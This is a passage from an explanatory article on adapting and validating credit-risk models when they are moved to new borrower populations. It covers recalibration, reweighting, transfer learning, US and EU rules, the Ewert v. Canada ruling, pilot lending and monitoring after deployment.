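But recalibration cannot improve the model's ranking. As long as b is positive, applicants stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. In target B, fitting a alone gives movers a risk of 7.3% and others 1.6%. The average is right, and the lender would correctly approve everyone, but the model still rates movers as more than four times as risky as others when the two groups are equally safe. Fitting b too gives b = 0 and a risk of 5% for everyone, which is correct but leaves the lender with no ranking.

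An adjustment fitted to all borrowers may also do little for a small group. If recent immigrants make up 5% of a lender's borrowers, recalibrating on everyone will hardly correct the overestimate of their risk. Recalibrating on immigrants alone would correct their average predicted risk, but it would change the predicted odds of default as much for an immigrant with ten-year-old accounts as for one with new accounts.

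### Reweighting, or collecting data where the source is thin

Under covariate shift, a developer can use importance weights to retrain the model as well as to estimate its performance. Retraining this way helps if the model is too simple to be accurate for every kind of applicant, because the weights make it fit best for the kinds most common in the new population.

Suppose 2% of borrowers default on loans equal to one year's income, 4% on loans of two years' income and 18% on loans of three. The lender fits a straight line to source data in which these loans make up 49%, 49% and 2% of the total. The line predicts a risk of only 8% for the largest loans. In a new city, half the loans are for two years' income and half for three. If the lender refits the line with the source loans weighted to match this mix, it predicts the correct default rates of 4% and 18%.

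Weighting also makes the model depend heavily on a few records. Only 20 of the 1,000 source records are for the largest loans, but they now carry half the total weight. We would expect only three or four defaults among them, so the 95% margin of error around the 18% estimate is about 17 percentage points. Capping the weights would reduce this noise but move the line back towards its original, wrong position. The lender would do better to collect more outcomes for large loans.

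Cai and colleagues tried both repairs on census data. When the training data overrepresented people aged 25 or under, their method attributed most of the loss to a changed mix of inputs. Retraining with weights raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. In the severe case described earlier, where the training data included nobody over 25, the method attributed most of the loss to kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data. Weighting could not help there, so the researchers added older people to the data.

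A more ambitious approach trains a neural network to represent its inputs so that the two populations are hard to tell apart. Cai and colleagues tested one such method, a *domain adversarial neural network*, on satellite images. It reduced the loss from differences in the represented inputs but increased the loss from differences in outcomes for the same representation. Overall, the network did no better on the target population than one trained in the ordinary way. A lender that used this method to make newcomers and settled residents indistinguishable might likewise erase facts that affect repayment.

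### Repairing a changed relation

Under concept shift, a model trained on reweighted source data still learns the source population's relation between inputs and outcome. The developer can look for a missing input that explains the difference, as education did for employment in Maryland. Cai and colleagues point out that adding an input can cost less than collecting enough target outcomes to train a new model. If no such input is available, the developer has to train the model on target outcomes, and the number required depends on how wrong the model already is.

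Suppose the imported model gives movers a 20% risk, and the lender could instead use the default rate it observes among n local movers. The average squared error of the observed rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate. The squared error of the imported figure is d², where d is its distance from the truth. The local rate is therefore better on average once

n > p(1 − p) / d²

| True default rate among local movers | Local movers needed to improve on the imported 20% |
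|---|---|
| 5% | 3 |
| 15% | About 50 |
| 18% | About 370 |
| 20% | No number is enough |

At the break-even point, a simple average of the two figures has half the squared error of either. This is the argument for adapting an imported model instead of discarding it. But the lender doesn't know d, and a real model has many relations to estimate.

Experiments also suggest that a few outcomes help most when the relation has changed a lot. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 7,650 moves of a model from one US state to another in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They wrote each census record as text, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small neural network on the numbers from 20,000 source records. They then *fine-tuned* the network (continued its training) on 32 people from the target state.

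Fine-tuning raised the F1 score for predicting public health insurance by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 moves with the largest concept shift. Fine-tuning only a small part of the network's weights worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them, except that one partial method did worse on the insurance task.

Zeng and colleagues used 64 outcomes in total, 32 for fine-tuning and 32 more, 16 of each kind, to choose the training settings. A lender with a 5% default rate would have to observe about 320 loans to find the 16 defaulters for a set of 32. The researchers also tried using all 64 outcomes to choose the settings. Splitting them was clearly better for two of the three prediction tasks and marginally better for the third.

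### Transfer learning for new kinds of loan

*Transfer learning* means training a model on plentiful source data and then adjusting part of it with a smaller amount of target data. Suryanto, Mahidadia and colleagues tested this on Lending Club loans in *Credit Risk Modeling Using Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2022). The source data were up to 100,000 loans for paying off other debts, and the main target was loans to small businesses, which default more often. They trained a neural network on the source data, then retrained only its last layer on the target data. The table gives the results, converted to AUC.

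| Target loans | Source only | Last layer retrained | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,831 small-business | 0.579 | 0.651 | 0.636 |
| 6,686 small-business | 0.618 | 0.644 | 0.637 |
| 12,114 small-business | 0.405 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| 13,794 small-business | 0.598 | 0.675 | 0.676 |
| 12,734 car | 0.631 | 0.724 | 0.718 |

The transferred network slightly outperformed one trained only on the target when there were 1,831 small-business loans, but the advantage disappeared with 13,794. Even in the first row, the gain was small compared with the variation between test runs. Both networks did far better than the unadjusted source network, but that comparison is less reliable because some of the source results were erratic. The average of 0.405 in the third row is worse than chance, and the results varied so much between runs that unstable training may be part of the reason.

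Retraining more of the network did not help. With 1,831 loans, the most heavily retrained version had an AUC of 0.587. It may have overfit the small sample, but it still performed worse with 13,794 loans, so its more complicated design may also have contributed.

In *Building a Credit Risk Model using Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation*, Suryanto, Guan and colleagues tested transfer learning on as few as 695 medical loans, about 106 of which had defaulted. Retraining the last layer of a pretrained network gave an AUC of 0.639, compared with 0.597 for a network trained only on the medical loans. They report a p-value below 0.01, but this understates the uncertainty because they repeatedly split the same 695 loans.

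They also tried rescaling the source inputs to match the target's before training. Rescaling every input reduced the AUC by 0.177, to 0.462. Rescaling only the loan amount, monthly payment, borrower's income and ratio of income to loan amount instead raised the AUC by 0.026. This suggests that a loan's size can be judged relative to its market, but a credit grade loses its meaning when rescaled. The researchers chose the best of several combinations, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

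All these loans came from one platform in one country, and all the borrowers had passed its approval process. The experiments support transfer between kinds of loan but give only indirect evidence about transfer between countries. The 2022 article also leaves unresolved how to prevent *negative transfer*, which happens when source data make a model worse in the target.

### Pooled, adapted or local

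The anaemia study by Brima and colleagues covered 16 countries and four kinds of model. When all the available data were used, a local model had a higher AUC than one trained on the other 15 countries in 61 of 64 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. Each local model was trained on at least about 1,000 children. The three exceptions were all logistic regressions. In Liberia, one of the three, the local model had an AUC of only 0.529, compared with 0.594 for the model trained on the other countries.

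The researchers also trained local models on smaller samples, down to 1% of a country's records, which is 13 children in Armenia and 100 in Guatemala. When the models were trained on fewer than about 200 children, TabPFN, the network pre-trained on artificial tables, ranked children better than the others. With almost no local data, its AUC was about 0.10 to 0.15 higher than that of logistic regression in Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and Gambia. The tree models caught up as the samples grew.

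These small-sample models used no records from other countries, so the experiment does not show when a local model starts to outperform an imported one. The study also did not adapt a pooled model with local outcomes, and such a model might have done better than either.

Adding countries to the training data can make a model's predictions worse. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) describes an income model trained on a limited sample from California. Adding data from Puerto Rico substantially worsens its predictions for most US states, because they resemble California more closely. Brima and colleagues also warn against simply combining surveys, because some countries then influence the model more than others. Guatemala, for example, supplied nearly eight times as many children as Armenia. A developer can instead weight each country, choosing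 the weights by how well the model predicts outcomes in the target population.

For a lender with a few hundred local outcomes, a sensible compromise is to keep the imported scorecard and estimate only the corrections it has reason to expect. For recent immigrants, that might be

ln(odds of repayment) = imported score + a + c × (points for account age)

Suppose the immigrants' repayments give a = 0.60 and c = −0.4, so account age keeps 60% of its original effect. The predicted risk for the immigrant with new accounts would fall from 19% to 11%, while the prediction for one with ten-year-old accounts would stay the same. Unlike recalibration, this adjustment can change the ranking, and it adds only two numbers to estimate. The lender would still need repayment data from immigrants with a range of account ages, and would have to identify them without using national origin where the law forbids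 it.

A full local scorecard becomes a better option as outcomes accumulate, especially if several relations differ or the new country records useful inputs that the source lacks. The small-business results suggest that a few thousand local loans may remove most of the advantage of source data, but this depends on how many of them default and how similar the populations are.

Whichever repair the lender chooses, it should set aside some target outcomes to test the repaired model. If it has 600 borrowers with a 10% default rate and uses 400 for the repair, the other 200 will include about 20 defaults, and the margin of error around their default rate will be about 4 percentage points. A test of that size could reveal a serious failure but not a small one. The lender can compare several repairs by cross-validation within the 400, but if it also uses the 200 to choose among them, it will need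 new borrowers for the final test.

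## Deciding whether the model may be used

A lender that has tested its model, and perhaps repaired it, still has to decide whether the results are good enough. US and EU rules both call for evidence about the people a lender serves, but neither sets a minimum AUC or a maximum calibration error.

### Borrowed scorecards under US law

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, which writes the regulation, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system by four conditions:

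1. The data compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. The developers built the system to judge applicants in light of the lender's legitimate business interests.
3. They developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. Someone revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed to keep its predictive ability.

A lender may obtain a scoring system from someone else if the system meets the same conditions. If the lender cannot validate it on its own borrowers during development, it must do so once it has enough of them. A system that fails this test loses its status "for that creditor", even if it works well for the company that built it. The regulation therefore treats validity as specific to each lender's borrowers, but it lets a lender start using a system before any outcomes for its own borrowers are available.

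According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.2*, the definition only determines whether a system may use the applicant's age as a predictive factor. A system that fails the test counts as "judgmental" and may consider age only in a narrower way. The definition does not stop a lender from using an unvalidated scorecard that leaves age out. The restriction on using age does not mention the age of an applicant's accounts, which is a different input.

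The commentary makes each lender responsible for revalidating the model on its own data, but does not set a schedule. It suggests two checks, each of which could miss a problem with a new group. The first is population stability, which cannot detect a pure concept shift. The second is the delinquency rate in each score band. Suppose recent immigrants make up 5% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 10%, and only 5% of those immigrants default. The rate for the whole band is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 5% = 9.75%, which few lenders would question. A reviewer should ask for the rate in each band for immigrants alone.

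CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, left the four conditions unchanged but removed the "effects test". Under that test, a neutral practice that fell more heavily on a protected group could be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, unless the lender could justify it. The old commentary said that neutral factors in a credit score could be challenged on this basis. The new commentary covers a neutral factor only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy in order to favour or disadvantage a protected group. Evidence that account age overstates immigrants' risk would therefore no longer be enough by itself to support a challenge.

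This may change again. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 and that four organisations have asked a federal court to overturn them. The two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027.

The commentary also says that a lender may not refuse people because they come from a particular country, but may take immigration status into account. Immigration status might help a lender identify newcomers and test its scorecard on them separately. But it is only a rough guide to the length of a credit file, because a permanent resident may have arrived two or twenty years ago.

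### What EU law will require from December 2027

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 10(4) requires a high-risk system's data sets to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. The article covers training, validation and testing data, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. If developers build a system without training a model, for example by having experts choose the points, the duty applies only to the testing data.

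These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope (2026), which represents leasing companies, reports that an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. A lender's credit model would normally be stand-alone. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

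Article 10(4) addresses the right issue for a lender taking a German scorecard to Spain, but a developer could meet it in a strong or a weak way. The strong way is to include Spanish repayments in the testing data. The Act allows a combination of data sets to supply the required characteristics, so a large German set and a smaller Spanish one might be enough. The weak way is to reweight German records to match the mix of Spanish applicants, which cannot distinguish target A from target B. Someone reviewing the lender's file should look for Spanish repayment outcomes, because a map of where the applicants live is little evidence that the scorecard works there.

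### When nobody has tested the tool

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered what an organisation must do when it has reason to doubt a tool but no proof either way. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. The scores could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of release.

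Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. An appeal court had rejected Ewert's claim because he had not shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven to two, holding that the service had breached its duty because it had known of the concern since 2000 and kept using the tools without doing the research to resolve it. The two dissenting judges thought that the duty covered the accuracy of the service's records but not the validity of its tests. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, and the Court did not find that the tools were biased.

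The Court declared that the service had broken the law but did not order it to stop using the tools. To keep using them, the service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners and, depending on the results, change them or stop. Progress on the wider problem seems to have been slow. In 2022 the Auditor General of Canada found that the service was still placing Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security disproportionately often. But those placements depend largely on a different scale, and unequal placement rates do not show whether a scale predicts equally well for each group.

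The ruling rests on one Canadian statute and does not bind lenders. Its reasoning is still useful to anyone reviewing a model, because it makes the organisation that uses the tool responsible for investigating, rather than the person being scored, who rarely has the data to prove a score wrong.

### What each kind of error costs

A cut-off implies a view about costs. Let a repaid loan earn G and a default lose L. Lending to someone with risk p is worthwhile if (1 − p) · G is greater than p · L, which means

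p < G / (G + L)

With a cut-off of 10%, L must be 9G, so this lender treats the loss from one default as equal to the profit from nine repaid loans. In the table, the profit on one repaid loan is 1, and totals are per 100 applicants.

| Policy | Target A: movers default at 20% | Target B: movers default at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Use the rule and refuse movers | +20 | +20 |
| Accept everyone | −40 | +50 |
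| Lend to nobody | 0 | 0 |

In B, using the rule earns the lender 30 less than accepting everyone, while in A it earns 60 more. A lender that had to choose without data on outcomes should therefore accept all movers only if it thought B at least twice as likely as A. These figures cover only the lender's money and leave out the harm to the movers it refuses, 57 of 60 of whom would have repaid in B.

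### Five possible decisions

| Decision | Evidence that justifies it | Risk of bad loans | Risk of needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model unchanged | Local outcomes match its predictions near the cut-off and in each important group, including people it would refuse | Defaults in groups too small to test | Good applicants in those groups stay refused, and nobody notices |
| Use it with a new cut-off | It ranks people well, but all its odds are wrong by about the same factor | The new cut-off is too high | The new cut-off is too low |
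| Use it for part of the population | It passes for some applicants and fails, or lacks evidence, for the rest | Small where the evidence is good | People outside that part wait longer or get no loan |
| Run a pilot with human review | There are few outcomes and no known fault, and the lender can afford the losses | Limited by the size of the pilot | Most good applicants whom the model refuses stay refused until it ends |
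| Do not use it | Its ranking is close to chance, an essential input has lost its meaning, or a pilot would do too much harm | Depends on what replaces the model | Depends on what replaces the model |

A new cut-off is the easiest change to make. Suppose everyone's odds of default are 2.2 times what the model predicts. To keep refusing people whose true risk is above 10%, the lender should refuse those with a predicted risk above 4.8%, because 0.048 / 0.952 × 2.2 = 0.11, which is the odds for a 10% risk. The predictions are still too low, so a lender that also uses them to set interest rates has to recalibrate the model. No cut-off would make the rule useful in target B, where it ranks people no better than chance.

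Partial use can mean trusting only one of the model's two answers. The Federal Reserve found that recent immigrants fell behind on payments less often than their credit scores predicted. If a lender's own data show the same error, it can accept the model's approvals of immigrants, who are probably safer than predicted, and review its refusals. If the lender singled out immigrants only after seeing the outcomes, it should check that the error also appears among new borrowers.

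For targets A and B, a pilot is the obvious choice. Lending to 100 randomly chosen movers would probably be enough to tell the two cities apart, but 5 defaults among 100 loans would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%, which is above the cut-off. With 10 defaults among 200 loans, the upper limit is about 9%. By the lender's accounting, 200 loans would lose about 200 in A and earn about 100 in B. If another 10,000 people apply after the results arrive, discovering that the city is B is worth 3,000. Ignoring the small chance of a misleading result, the pilot pays for itself on average if the chance of B is above roughly 6%.

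Human reviewers are useful in a pilot if they can learn what the model does not record, such as why an applicant moved. But they can spoil the pilot by choosing which of the 200 movers get loans, because the lender would then see outcomes only for the movers they liked. They should leave the selection random and write down their judgment of each applicant, so that the lender can later compare their judgments with the model's.

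Rejecting a model also requires comparing it with the method that would be used instead. A model with an AUC of 0.62 may be worth using if loan officers' own judgments achieve 0.55. The case for rejecting a model is strongest when its errors are severe and it cannot be tested safely. A prison service cannot easily release a random sample of the people a tool rates as dangerous, so it may never learn how often the tool is wrong about them.

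### Monitoring after release

If default means a payment 90 days late within 18 months, the lender will not know until July 2028 how its loans from January 2027 turned out. By then it will have made another year and a half of loans with the same model. It needs some measures that are available sooner, and it should write down in advance what result would make it stop using the model. In the table, "clearly" means the whole 95% interval lies on one side of the limit.

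| Measure | Available after | Result that restricts or stops use |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or redefined inputs | Days | An important input stops arriving or changes its meaning: stop at once |
| Mix of applicants, for example by the stability index | Weeks | None by itself, but staff should find out what changed |
| Early defaults among each month's loans | 6 months | More than a preset limit: pause similar loans |
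| Default rate just below the cut-off | 18 months | Clearly above 10%: stop approving this band |
| Default rate in a random sample of refused applicants | 18 months | Clearly below 10%: stop refusing people like them |
| AUC for all applicants, with the sample weighted up | 18 months | Not clearly above 0.5 despite a large sample: stop using the model |

The random sample has to continue on a small scale after the pilot, because repayments by approved borrowers do not show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

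The limit for early defaults depends on how quickly defaults usually build up. Suppose 30% of the defaults that occur within 18 months in the source population have happened by month six. A month's 1,000 loans with an average predicted risk of 8% should then produce about 24 defaults by month six, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.024 × 0.976) = 4.8. With an alarm at 34 defaults, a year of monthly checks would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An alarm at 39 reduces that chance to about 3% and would still catch about nine in ten months in which the risk had doubled. If borrowers in the new city tend to default later than those in the source population, early results will look better than they should, so the lender should replace the 30% share with a local figure once its first loans have run for 18 months.

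Defaults may also rise for reasons unrelated to the new population, such as a recession that affects borrowers in the old market too. The lender can check by comparing loans of the same age and predicted risk in both places. If defaults have risen equally in both, the model is out of date and needs attention in both. If they have risen only in the new city, the lender should pause lending to the affected groups there while it looks for a local cause.
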